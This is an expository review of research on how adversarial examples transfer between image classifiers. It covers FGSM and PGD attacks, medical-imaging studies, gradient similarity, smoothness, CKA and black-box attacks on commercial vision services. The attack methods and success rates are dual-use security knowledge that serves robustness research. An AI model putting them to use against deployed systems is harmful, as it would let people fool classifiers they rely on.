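# How regularisation, loss functions, data augmentation and skip connections affect the transfer of adversarial attacks between neural networks

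## Transfer attacks and the question of shared training settings

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered very slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. To a person, the altered image typically looks the same as the original. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a wrong class of their choosing, and found one for every image and network they tried. A fairly large share of the images that fooled one network also fooled others, including networks with a different number of layers, different starting weights or different training data.

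An adversarial attack transfers when an input made to fool one network also fools another. Transfer matters for security because it lets an attacker fool a system without seeing inside it. People often attribute it to similarity between the two networks, but many of a developer's choices could make networks more similar: how heavily to penalise large weights, which loss function to minimise, how to crop and distort the training images, and whether to let signals skip layers. Which of these choices affect transfer is a separate question that is harder to test than it looks.

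### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights. Some black-box attackers send many images to the target, the network under attack, and learn from its outputs. Transfer attackers instead compute adversarial examples on a surrogate, a network of their own. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies that the attacker has full access to the surrogate and sends no queries to the target while computing the examples. Some papers, including *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), call the target the victim.

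In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that existing attacks described as black-box implicitly rely on the target's training dataset or on knowing its number of classes, which inflates their transfer scores.

Attackers also differ in their goals. Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the added perturbation and $f$ for the target. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer, so $f(x+\delta) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $f(x+\delta) = t$ for one particular wrong label $t$, which is much harder to achieve. Papers usually score untargeted attacks by the transfer success rate, which is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that are also misclassified by the target. Some report robust accuracy under transfer instead, which is one minus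 that rate.

### Two standard attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability for the image $x$. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for every colour value in the image, and the sign of each entry indicates whether slightly increasing that value would raise or lower the loss.

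Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest way to use it, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

The attack moves every colour value by the same amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label $t$ and subtracts the step to lower the loss for $t$.

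Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such small steps do damage. If the model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. Each input moves by at most $\epsilon$, but the effects add up over many inputs, and a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 of them. On this view, an adversarial example works mostly because of its direction, so it will also work against any network whose gradient points roughly the same way. The gradients of two networks with the same task plausibly do. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models, each fitted to a different sample of handwritten 3s and 7s, which end up with similar weights and therefore similar adversarial examples.

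Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it reads

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(i)}, y))\right)$$

The attacker takes a step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ resets any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest value within that limit. Attackers often start from a random point within the limit and run the procedure several times. In a transfer attack, $\theta$ in both formulas stands for the surrogate's weights, because those are the only weights the attacker has.

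The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 assumes values rescaled to between 0 and 1, and allows each value to move by at most 8 of the original 255 steps. Comparisons between papers need to account for the scale, because a budget of 0.02 on images rescaled to between −1 and 1 is only about 2.5 steps.

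### How the question arose

The question of shared training settings comes largely from medical imaging. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) pointed out that most studies of transfer used the same training images, pre-processing, augmentation, initialisation and loss function for the surrogate and target. Because those studies did not vary the shared settings, they could not show how much these contributed to transfer.

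They varied two training settings. The first was whether the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Many medical developers start from a network already trained to classify these photographs, then continue training it on scans. The second was whether the surrogate and target had learned from the same medical images. The three tasks were detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and spotting cancer that has spread to lymph nodes in tissue images. For each task they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, two well-known image architectures, twice from ImageNet weights and twice from random weights. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and PGD, untargeted and without queries, at the budget of 0.02 just described, which they chose as the largest that still looked subtle. As a check, they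 randomly shuffled the perturbations across the pixels. At this budget the shuffled noise lowered performance by at most 0.01, so the damage came almost entirely from the pattern of the perturbation rather than its size.

They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect network has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that the network tends to rank the images the wrong way round. For the X-rays, they averaged the AUC over the conditions. The table shows the results when surrogate and target had different architectures. The percentage in brackets is the share of the target's clean AUC that remained after the attack, so a low percentage means strong transfer.

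| Target starts from | Surrogate starts from | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 (25%) | 0.50 (65%) | 0.75 (86%) |
| Random weights | Random weights | 0.55 (64%) | 0.64 (86%) | 0.71 (82%) |
| Random weights | ImageNet | 0.71 (83%) | 0.65 (86%) | 0.69 (80%) |
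| ImageNet | Random weights | 0.86 (92%) | 0.59 (76%) | 0.75 (86%) |

On the retina images, the attack lowered the target network's AUC from 0.94 to 0.24 when both networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, and from 0.86 to 0.55 when both started from random weights. When the two pre-trained networks also shared an architecture, the target's AUC fell to 0.00, meaning that it scored the negative image higher in practically every pair of one positive and one negative image.

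The effect reversed on the lymph node images, where the attack worked better between randomly initialised networks, slightly so across architectures and clearly so within one (0.41, against 0.61 for pre-trained pairs). Bortsova and colleagues noted that pre-training had not improved clean performance on that task. They suggest that networks which benefit from ImageNet pre-training also keep more of what they learned from it, and that these shared features bring their decision boundaries closer together. Identical starting weights cannot fully explain the effect of pre-training, since different architectures cannot share them. The pattern did not hold when the researchers cut the target's training set to a tenth of its size. Pre-training still brought no gain on the lymph node images (a clean AUC of 0.79, against 0.81 from random weights), yet the pre-trained pairs were now slightly more vulnerable.

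The training images mattered too. They split each dataset in half by patient and started every network from random weights. On the retina task, attacks from a surrogate with the target's architecture and the target's half of the data reduced AUC to 0.44. Training the surrogate on the other half reduced it only to 0.56, and training it on half of that other half reduced it only to 0.75. On the lymph node images, switching the surrogate to the other half raised AUC from 0.41 to 0.67 when the architectures matched but only from 0.71 to 0.74 when they differed, so different data weakened the attack only slightly once the difference in architecture had already weakened it.

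They therefore advised developers to disclose less about a system's design and to rely less on standard components and public data. Later work supports the worry about pre-training. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* shows that perturbations computed only from ordinary photographs can fool medical classifiers built on pre-trained networks. The advice about secrecy has held up less well. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) examines 3,540 surrogate–target pairs drawn from 60 detectors. Transfer was higher when the two shared a backbone (the main feature-extracting network) or their training or pre-training data. But attacks from some surrogates succeeded without a close match, and the paper concludes that hiding these details does not establish robustness.

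Bortsova and colleagues ended with a list of other "similarity-promoting" settings to study. It includes weight decay, which penalises large weights, and deformation consistency regularisation, which trains a network to respond consistently to an image before and after warping. It also includes the loss function, pre-processing, data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) and popular architectures such as ResNets, whose skip connections an earlier paper had linked to vulnerability. They tested none of these settings, and in their experiments every network used the same loss function and every network on a given task used the same pre-processing and augmentation.

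### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Higher transfer alone would not confirm the hypothesis that these settings are "similarity-promoting". A setting can raise transfer by making two networks more alike when both use it (the matching effect). It can also raise transfer by making a network better for crafting attacks, whatever the target (a surrogate effect), or easier to attack, whatever the surrogate (a target effect).

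Suppose a training setting, Z, affects transfer only through whether the surrogate and target match. Attacks succeed 50% of the time when both networks use Z or neither does, and 30% of the time when only one does. An experimenter who adds Z only to the target sees success drop from 50% to 30% and reports that Z is a defence. Another, who adds Z only to the surrogate, sees the same drop and reports that Z ruins surrogates. Both are wrong, because an attacker who trains a surrogate with Z succeeds 50% of the time against the "defended" network. An experimenter who adds Z to both networks at once sees no change from 50%, so Z appears to have no effect. Identifying the matching effect requires testing all four combinations.

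The table above covers all four combinations of surrogate and target for pre-training, and the retina column looks a lot like the invented case. The target collapsed, to 25% of its AUC, only when both networks were pre-trained, which is a large matching effect. Against a randomly initialised surrogate, the pre-trained target kept 92% of its AUC and the randomly initialised one kept 64%, so a test with that surrogate alone would make pre-training look like a defence. Against randomly initialised targets, the pre-trained surrogate's attacks were weaker than the random one's. In the X-ray column, the pre-trained target kept less of its AUC than the random target against either surrogate (65% and 76%, compared with 86% both times), so most of what pre-training did across architectures looks like a target effect, with a smaller contribution from matching. These are averages over a handful of networks,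 and I would not rely on gaps of a few points, but the patterns in the two columns are clearly different.

Transfer rates between two networks also differ by direction. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial examples. Examples made on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The networks' similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the gap, which must come from a surrogate effect, a target effect or both.

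Differences in perturbation size can produce a similar gap. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues varied weight decay in simple linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Examples made on the most heavily penalised classifier fooled the most lightly penalised one 71.9% of the time. Examples made on the lightly penalised classifier fooled the heavily penalised one only 22.7% of the time, barely above that classifier's 21.2% error rate on clean training images. But the more successful examples also had more than twice the distortion (0.14 against 0.062), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from weight decay and how much from perturbation size. Using the same perturbation budget for every attack removes this problem.

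Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, formalised the distinction with separate measures of how sensitive the target is, how closely the two networks' gradients align, and how variable the surrogate's loss is. They found that strong regularisation tends to make a network both a better surrogate and a harder target, so a developer who uses it may protect their own system while giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking other systems.

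## How similarity between networks is measured and how it relates to transfer

Two networks can be similar in the direction of their loss gradients, in how their internal activations group images, or in their predictions. A pair can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Gradient similarity has the most direct mathematical link to transfer.

### Gradient similarity

From here on, $F$ is the surrogate, $G$ is the target, and $L_F$ and $L_G$ are their losses on the same labelled image. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two loss gradients:

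$$S(F,G) = \frac{\nabla_x L_F \cdot \nabla_x L_G}{\|\nabla_x L_F\| \, \|\nabla_x L_G\|}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the gradients point in the same direction, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. Researchers usually average the similarity over many images.

To see why it matters, take a small perturbation $\delta$. To a first approximation, it changes the target's loss by the dot product of $\delta$ with the target's gradient:

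$$L_G(x+\delta) - L_G(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_x L_G$$

The attacker has to use the surrogate's gradient instead. If the budget $\epsilon$ limits the length of the perturbation, the best first-order step against the surrogate is $\delta = \epsilon \, \nabla_x L_F / \|\nabla_x L_F\|$. Substituting this into the line above gives

$$L_G(x+\delta) - L_G(x) \approx \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L_G\| \, S(F,G)$$

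The rise in the target's loss equals the budget times the size of the target's gradient times the cosine similarity between the target's and surrogate's gradients. With a budget of 0.5, a target gradient of size 2 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the loss rises by 0.3. The size of the surrogate's gradient does not affect the rise, because the attacker rescales the step to use the whole budget.

The budget here limits the length of the whole perturbation (its $L_2$ norm), whereas a budget of 8/255 limits the change to each colour value separately (the $L_\infty$ norm). An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values. Changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a length of about 1.74. FGSM and PGD follow only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so the cosine predicts their effect only approximately.

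### Curvature and smoothness

The first-order formula assumes that the target's gradient stays the same along the way. The next term in the approximation corrects for this:

$$L_G(x+\delta) - L_G(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla_x L_G + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_G \, \delta$$

$H_G$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which describes how the gradient changes as the input changes. If the loss has curvature $\kappa$ in the direction of the perturbation, the correction is $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\epsilon^2$. In the worked example with a cosine of 0.3, a curvature of 4 would add 0.5 to the rise of 0.3, while a curvature of −2 would subtract 0.25, leaving a rise of 0.05.

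Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, define a network's smoothness as the largest eigenvalue of this Hessian, averaged over images:

$$\sigma_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sigma\left(\nabla_x^2 L_F(x,y)\right)\right]$$

The largest eigenvalue is the greatest upward curvature in any direction, so a smaller value means a smoother network. The surrogate's smoothness matters to an attacker because PGD recomputes the surrogate's gradient after every step, and after a perturbation $\delta$ that gradient is roughly $\nabla_x L_F(x) + H_F\,\delta$. If the surrogate is sharply curved, the later gradients can differ greatly from the first one and lead the attack towards peaks that the target's loss surface doesn't have. Any similarity between the two networks at the original image extends further from that image when the surrogate is smooth.

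The three quantities of Demontis and colleagues are the size of the target's input gradient, $\|\nabla_x L_G\|$; gradient alignment, which is the cosine defined above; and the variability of the surrogate's loss surface. This variability is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example when the attacker retrains the surrogate on fresh samples of data. If it is high, the attack probably exploits something specific to one training run. Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothness and variability are linked, since a smooth surface can have fewer local peaks within the budget.

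Gradient size depends only on the target and variability only on the surrogate, so they correspond to the target effect and the surrogate effect. Alignment depends on both networks, but a change to the surrogate alone can raise it, so it is not equivalent to the matching effect. Suppose every network's gradient combines a direction common to all networks on the task with a component of its own. If the surrogate and the target each have a cosine of 0.4 with the common direction, and their own components are unrelated, their gradient similarity is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A training setting that raises the surrogate's cosine to 0.6 raises the similarity to 0.24, even though the target's training hasn't changed. The surrogate would also become more similar to every other target, so the increase is a surrogate effect.

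### A lower bound on transfer

Zhang and colleagues connect these quantities to the probability of transfer with a lower bound, adapted from a 2021 result by Yang and colleagues. They count a transfer only when both networks classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. The bound is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F + \gamma_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}}$$

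where

- $1-\alpha$ is the least probability with which the attack fools the surrogate;
- $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ are the two networks' error rates on clean images;
- $\underline{S}$ is the lowest gradient similarity on any image;
- $c_F$ and $c_G$ are thresholds for how far a perturbation extends along each network's gradient.

The thresholds are

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \neq y} L_F(x+\delta, y') - L_F(x,y) - \bar{\sigma}_F\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_F(x,y)\|}$$

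$$c_G = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \neq y} L_G(x+\delta, y') - L_G(x,y) + \bar{\sigma}_G\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x L_G(x,y)\|}$$

with $\bar{\sigma}$ standing for the worst smoothness on any image.

The reasoning behind the bound has three steps. A perturbation that fools the surrogate must extend at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient. Two directions with cosine $S$ lie $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart, so the perturbation must also extend at least $c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ along the target's gradient. Any perturbation that extends more than $c_G$ along the target's gradient makes the target fail. The two fractions turn these distances into a probability, after allowing for cases where the attack doesn't fool the surrogate.

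The bound rises when the attack fools the surrogate more reliably, when the networks are more accurate, and when their gradients are more similar. A smoother surrogate also raises the bound, because its smaller $\bar{\sigma}_F$ increases $c_F$.

None of this proves that smoothness or similarity causes transfer, because the actual transfer rate can stay the same, or even fall, while its lower bound rises. The bound here is also very low. In the most favourable case, neither network makes errors on clean images, the attack always fools the surrogate, $c_F$ is at its maximum of $\epsilon$, and $c_G$ is zero, which is roughly its minimum for a network that classifies some images with near certainty. The bound is then $1 - \sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$, which is above zero only if the gradient similarity exceeds 0.5 on every image.

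Real networks fall far short of that. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured an average gradient similarity of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG16, both with standard training. Even if every image had that average value, the bound would be about −0.31, which guarantees nothing. Yet 71.4% of the adversarial examples transferred between these two architectures at a budget of 8/255. The theorem is a good reason to measure smoothness and gradient similarity, but only experiments can show that they matter.

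### How well the two factors track transfer

The largest set of such experiments comes from the same paper. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates in many ways and used them to attack a fixed group of targets with PGD. By default, the targets had standard training. On CIFAR-10, the surrogates were ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The researchers trained each kind of surrogate three times from different random seeds and averaged the results.

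The table gives the transfer success rates for surrogates with standard training, which are the baselines for every other training method in the study.

| Dataset | Target | Untargeted, 4/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 54.3% | 79.9% | 92.8% | 39.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | 53.6% | 80.1% | 93.3% | 43.6% |
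| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 70.7% | 93.0% | 98.6% | 68.8% |
| ImageNette | VGG16 | 11.2% | 28.7% | 61.7% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette | DenseNet-121 | 17.5% | 42.7% | 81.4% | 19.6% |
| ImageNette | MobileNetV2 | 7.6% | 18.3% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
| ImageNette | Xception | 8.7% | 18.5% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

These baselines limit what the later comparisons can show. Against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, a better surrogate can gain at most 7 points at 8/255, while against MobileNetV2 on ImageNette it could gain more than 80. The 79.9% figure has an error bar of ±3.4 points across seeds, so a difference of two or three points between training methods may be noise.

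For each target and budget, Zhang and colleagues correlated transfer rates with four properties of the surrogates. Gradient similarity had the strongest correlation in nearly every case (0.59 to 0.92). Attacks from smoother surrogates also transferred better (0.41 to 0.77). The surrogate's accuracy on clean images had little correlation with transfer (−0.26 to 0.29), and neither did the rate at which the attack fooled the surrogate. Together, smoothness and gradient similarity accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer rates.

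As the perturbation budget grew, transfer became less correlated with gradient similarity and more correlated with smoothness. Against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for gradient similarity fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The other CIFAR-10 targets followed the same pattern, and it was weaker on ImageNette. This is expected from the curvature argument, since a small perturbation barely leaves the region where the first gradient is accurate, while a large one goes well beyond it.

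These correlations are strong, but two features of the design limit what they mean for shared settings. Each training method changes many properties of a network at once, so the correlations with smoothness and similarity may partly reflect other properties. The targets also had standard training, so any surrogate trained differently was mismatched with its target, and the results cannot separate the effect of the surrogate's training from the effect of the mismatch. A smaller set of experiments on CIFAR-10 used VGG16 targets with other kinds of training.

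### Comparing internal activations

Gradient similarity requires access to the target's gradients. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares what happens inside two networks when they process ordinary images, and it works even when their layers differ in size. The researcher runs the same $n$ images through both networks and records the activations at one layer of each. For each network, they fill in an $n$ by $n$ table with the dot product of the activations for every pair of images, after subtracting the average activation. A large entry means that this network represents the two images similarly. Linear CKA, the simplest version, is the cosine between the two tables, $K$ and $M$:

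$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^2}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both networks arrange the images the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used CKA to test whether representation similarity predicts transfer. They compared 20 image classifiers from torchvision, a public library of standard architectures, and transferred 14 kinds of attack between them. Similarity scores ranged from 0.32, between a VGG11 and a DenseNet-201, to 0.57, between two small networks designed for mobile devices. Four correlation measures showed no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer for any attack. Some of the smaller networks and the DenseNets showed signs of a relationship, but the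 ResNets and RegNets showed none. Using a second score that compared only layers at similar depths changed the results little.

The one apparent success was a decision tree, which predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs. It closely predicted transfer rates for the black-box attacks and for the Carlini & Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate. But the tree received the number of layers in each network as well as the similarity score. Layer counts largely identify the network, and the same networks could appear in both the training and the test data. The tree could therefore have learned which targets are easy to fool without using similarity at all. Some targets were easier to fool than others, with transferred attacks succeeding 68% of the time on average against SqueezeNet and 87% against the largest RegNet.

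The null result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the similarity scores and most of the transfer rates cover narrow ranges, leaving little variation to correlate. Some of the success rates are odd enough to raise doubts about what was counted as a success. Transferred Carlini & Wagner attacks succeeded about 93% of the time, compared with roughly 87% for attacks made directly on the network under test. Such minimal perturbations usually transfer badly, because they barely cross the surrogate's own decision boundary. Targeted PGD also appeared to transfer better than untargeted PGD (75% against 46%), the reverse of the usual pattern.

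CKA is probably a poor predictor of transfer because it compares activations on clean images, whereas an attack depends on how the output changes when the image is perturbed. Two networks could have identical activations on every test image but quite different gradients at those images. CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot explain why the transfer rate between two networks depends on which one the attack was made on.

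### Alignment before the networks have learned anything

*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) found that adversarial directions can align long before networks have learned the same features of the data, which people usually assume is why gradients align. BenShmuel gave two fully connected networks independent random weights, trained them to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after every training step. The networks received the images in different orders, so their early steps used different photographs.

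Before training, the angle was close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. After one step it was below 40°, although both networks still had 50% accuracy, no better than chance. One network's accuracy began to improve only at the third step, and the other's at the tenth. BenShmuel saw the same effect in a convolutional network and in a VGG11 trained to distinguish goldfish from white sharks.

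His explanation is that once the updates to the first layer's weights outweigh the random starting weights, the adversarial direction follows those updates in both networks. The updates to different neurons' weights pointed in related directions, both within each network and between the two, at average angles of about 74° where chance would give 89°. A plausible reason is that each neuron's first update is a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and photographs have much more in common than random vectors do.

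The choice of optimiser affects how quickly this happens. Plain stochastic gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is usually small. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step that estimate equals the gradient's magnitude, so each weight moves up or down by almost exactly the learning rate. Adam's first updates are therefore much larger, and BenShmuel saw a stronger effect with Adam at the same learning rate.

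BenShmuel suggests that the early alignment may persist and bias studies of transfer between fully trained networks. If so, a shared optimiser and learning rate could make networks alike for reasons that have little to do with the task. His measurements don't establish this, because they are angles rather than attack success rates, and he converted every angle above 90° into its supplement, so that 150° became 30°. Two opposite directions would therefore count as perfectly aligned, even though a perturbation that raised one network's loss would lower the other's. The average cosine of 0.141 between the trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 corresponds to about 82°, much further apart than BenShmuel's pair after one step. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but a large early alignment evidently need not last until the end of training.

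### An objection from attacks on cloud services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, doubt that similarity is a useful explanation of transfer. They attacked commercial image-recognition services run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu without knowing the services' architectures or training data. They made the adversarial examples on their own surrogates, using 180 combinations of settings. The tasks were recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying faces as male or female. They attacked Google's service only on the object task.

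For objects, the study measured success in two ways. The misclassification rate is the share of adversarial examples for which the service no longer returns the correct label with enough confidence, which corresponds to untargeted transfer. The matching rate is the share for which the service returns the same wrong label as the surrogate, which corresponds to targeted transfer. The study then used regression to estimate how much each setting contributed.

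Pre-training the surrogate on ImageNet lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 percentage points and raised the matching rate by about 2. Mao and colleagues reason that both rates should have risen if pre-training had made the surrogate more similar to the services, and fallen if it had made it less similar. They conclude that "surrogate similarity" is not a suitable concept for transfer attacks, or at least not a straightforward one. In the face task, pre-training raised both rates.

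The argument counts against measuring similarity with any single number, especially accuracy, which the researchers had in mind. It is weaker against gradient similarity. An untargeted attack uses the gradient of the loss for the correct label, and a targeted attack uses the gradient of the loss for the chosen wrong label. Each gradient has its own cosine similarity with the corresponding gradient of the target network, and a change in training can raise one while lowering the other. The researchers suggest something similar, that a pre-trained surrogate may have a decision boundary further from the target's but better capture the direction towards each class.

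The effects are also small. Average misclassification rates ranged from 6.4% on Alibaba's service to 23.2% on Google's, so the choice of target mattered far more than pre-training. The two tasks were also not quite comparable, because the researchers retrained only the last layer of the pre-trained surrogates for objects but the whole network for faces. They attribute the different results to the simplicity of the face task, but the difference in fine-tuning could explain them just as well.

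A second finding is harder to explain by similarity between networks. The misclassification rate correlated much more strongly with the length of the perturbation (above 0.8) than with the largest change to any single colour value (at most 0.41). The first-order formula predicts that length matters, but large random noise also damages most classifiers, whichever surrogate is used. Mao and colleagues tried perturbations that moved every colour value by 0.1, up or down at random, drawing up to 1,000 for each image until one fooled the surrogate. These fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time and Amazon's 16.5%, without using any gradient. Bortsova and colleagues' shuffled perturbations were much smaller and did almost no harm, so this problem mainly affects studies that allow large perturbations and don't include random noise as a control.

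Mao and colleagues found that, among pre-trained VGG surrogates, the 16-layer version beat those with 11, 13 and 19 layers by about 8 points. This does not necessarily contradict Demontis and colleagues, who recommended less complex surrogates, because the two groups define complexity differently. Mao and colleagues use the number of layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues use the variability of the loss surface, which also depends on regularisation. A deep network can therefore have a smoother loss surface than a shallow one.

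### Agreement between decisions

The simplest measure of similarity ignores the inside of the networks and compares their answers. Agreement is the share of $n$ images to which both networks assign the same label:

$$A(F,G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[F(x_i) = G(x_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the labels match and 0 when they don't. On ordinary test images, this measure mostly reflects accuracy. Two networks that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the images, however differently they work. To avoid this problem, researchers measure agreement either on inputs other than the test images or only on mistakes.

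Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took the first approach in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*. They picked three images at a time and had both networks classify points across the plane that passes through all three. They measured reproducibility as the share of points on which the networks agreed. Networks with the same architecture but different random starts divided the planes in very similar ways, especially when the networks were wide. Changing the architecture visibly changed the decision regions. Most points on these planes are not natural images, so the test comes closer to transfer than agreement on photographs does, but it covers large distances between images rather than the tiny steps of an attack.

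*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2022) compared the mistakes of many ImageNet classifiers by counting, for each pair, the images that only one of the two networks got right. The more two networks' training methods differed, the less their errors overlapped. Networks trained on different datasets, or on different kinds of task such as matching images to captions, differed much more in their mistakes than networks that differed only in hyperparameters (the numerical settings of a training run).

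Weight decay and the learning rate are hyperparameters of this kind, so these results give some reason to expect that sharing or varying them will change similarity only modestly. This is tentative because neither paper attacked the networks, and two networks can agree on an image even when their gradients at that image point in quite different directions.

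## Weight decay, learning rate and other optimiser settings

The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Its settings modestly affect which images a network gets wrong, but they can greatly affect transfer. The experiments on weight decay seem to contradict one another. In one, surrogates with strong decay worked best. In another, most surrogates worked best with the same decay as their targets. In a third, targets with very weak decay were the hardest to fool.

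### The update rule

Most of the networks in these experiments learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. At step $t$, the optimiser draws a batch of $B$ training images, averages their gradients with respect to the weights, and adds a term for weight decay:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\theta_t$$

It then updates a running total $v$ and moves the weights:

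$$v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_t$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Weight decay $\lambda$ pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. Momentum $\mu$ is the fraction of the running total of gradients that carries over to the next step. If the gradient stayed constant, the total would build up to $1/(1-\mu)$ times that gradient, so a momentum of 0.9 would make the steps about ten times longer.

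*Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) and *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) use the same defaults on CIFAR-10: a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 128 images.

### From sharp solutions to input gradients

These settings also influence which solution the optimiser reaches. The sharpness of a solution is how strongly the training loss curves upwards around the final weights. Researchers usually measure it by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the weights, whereas smoothness, as defined earlier, uses the Hessian with respect to the input.

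The learning rate limits how sharp a solution the optimiser can settle in. Consider a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hw$, so a plain gradient step turns $w$ into $(1-\eta h)w$. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and moves the weight farther from the minimum. At a learning rate of 0.1, the optimiser cannot settle anywhere with a curvature above 20. At 10⁻⁴, the limit is 20,000. Momentum changes these numbers, but a smaller learning rate still allows sharper solutions.

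The average gradient of a small batch differs from that of the whole training set, and this noise tends to knock the weights out of narrow valleys. Larger batches have less noise, and smaller steps reduce its effect. In their review of earlier work, Zimmer and Karame report that raising the ratio of learning rate to batch size, $\eta/B$, tends to lower the largest eigenvalue. They also report that the product of learning rate and weight decay, $\eta\lambda$, acts like a penalty on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its outputs' derivatives. A high learning rate, strong weight decay and small batches should therefore all lead to flatter solutions.

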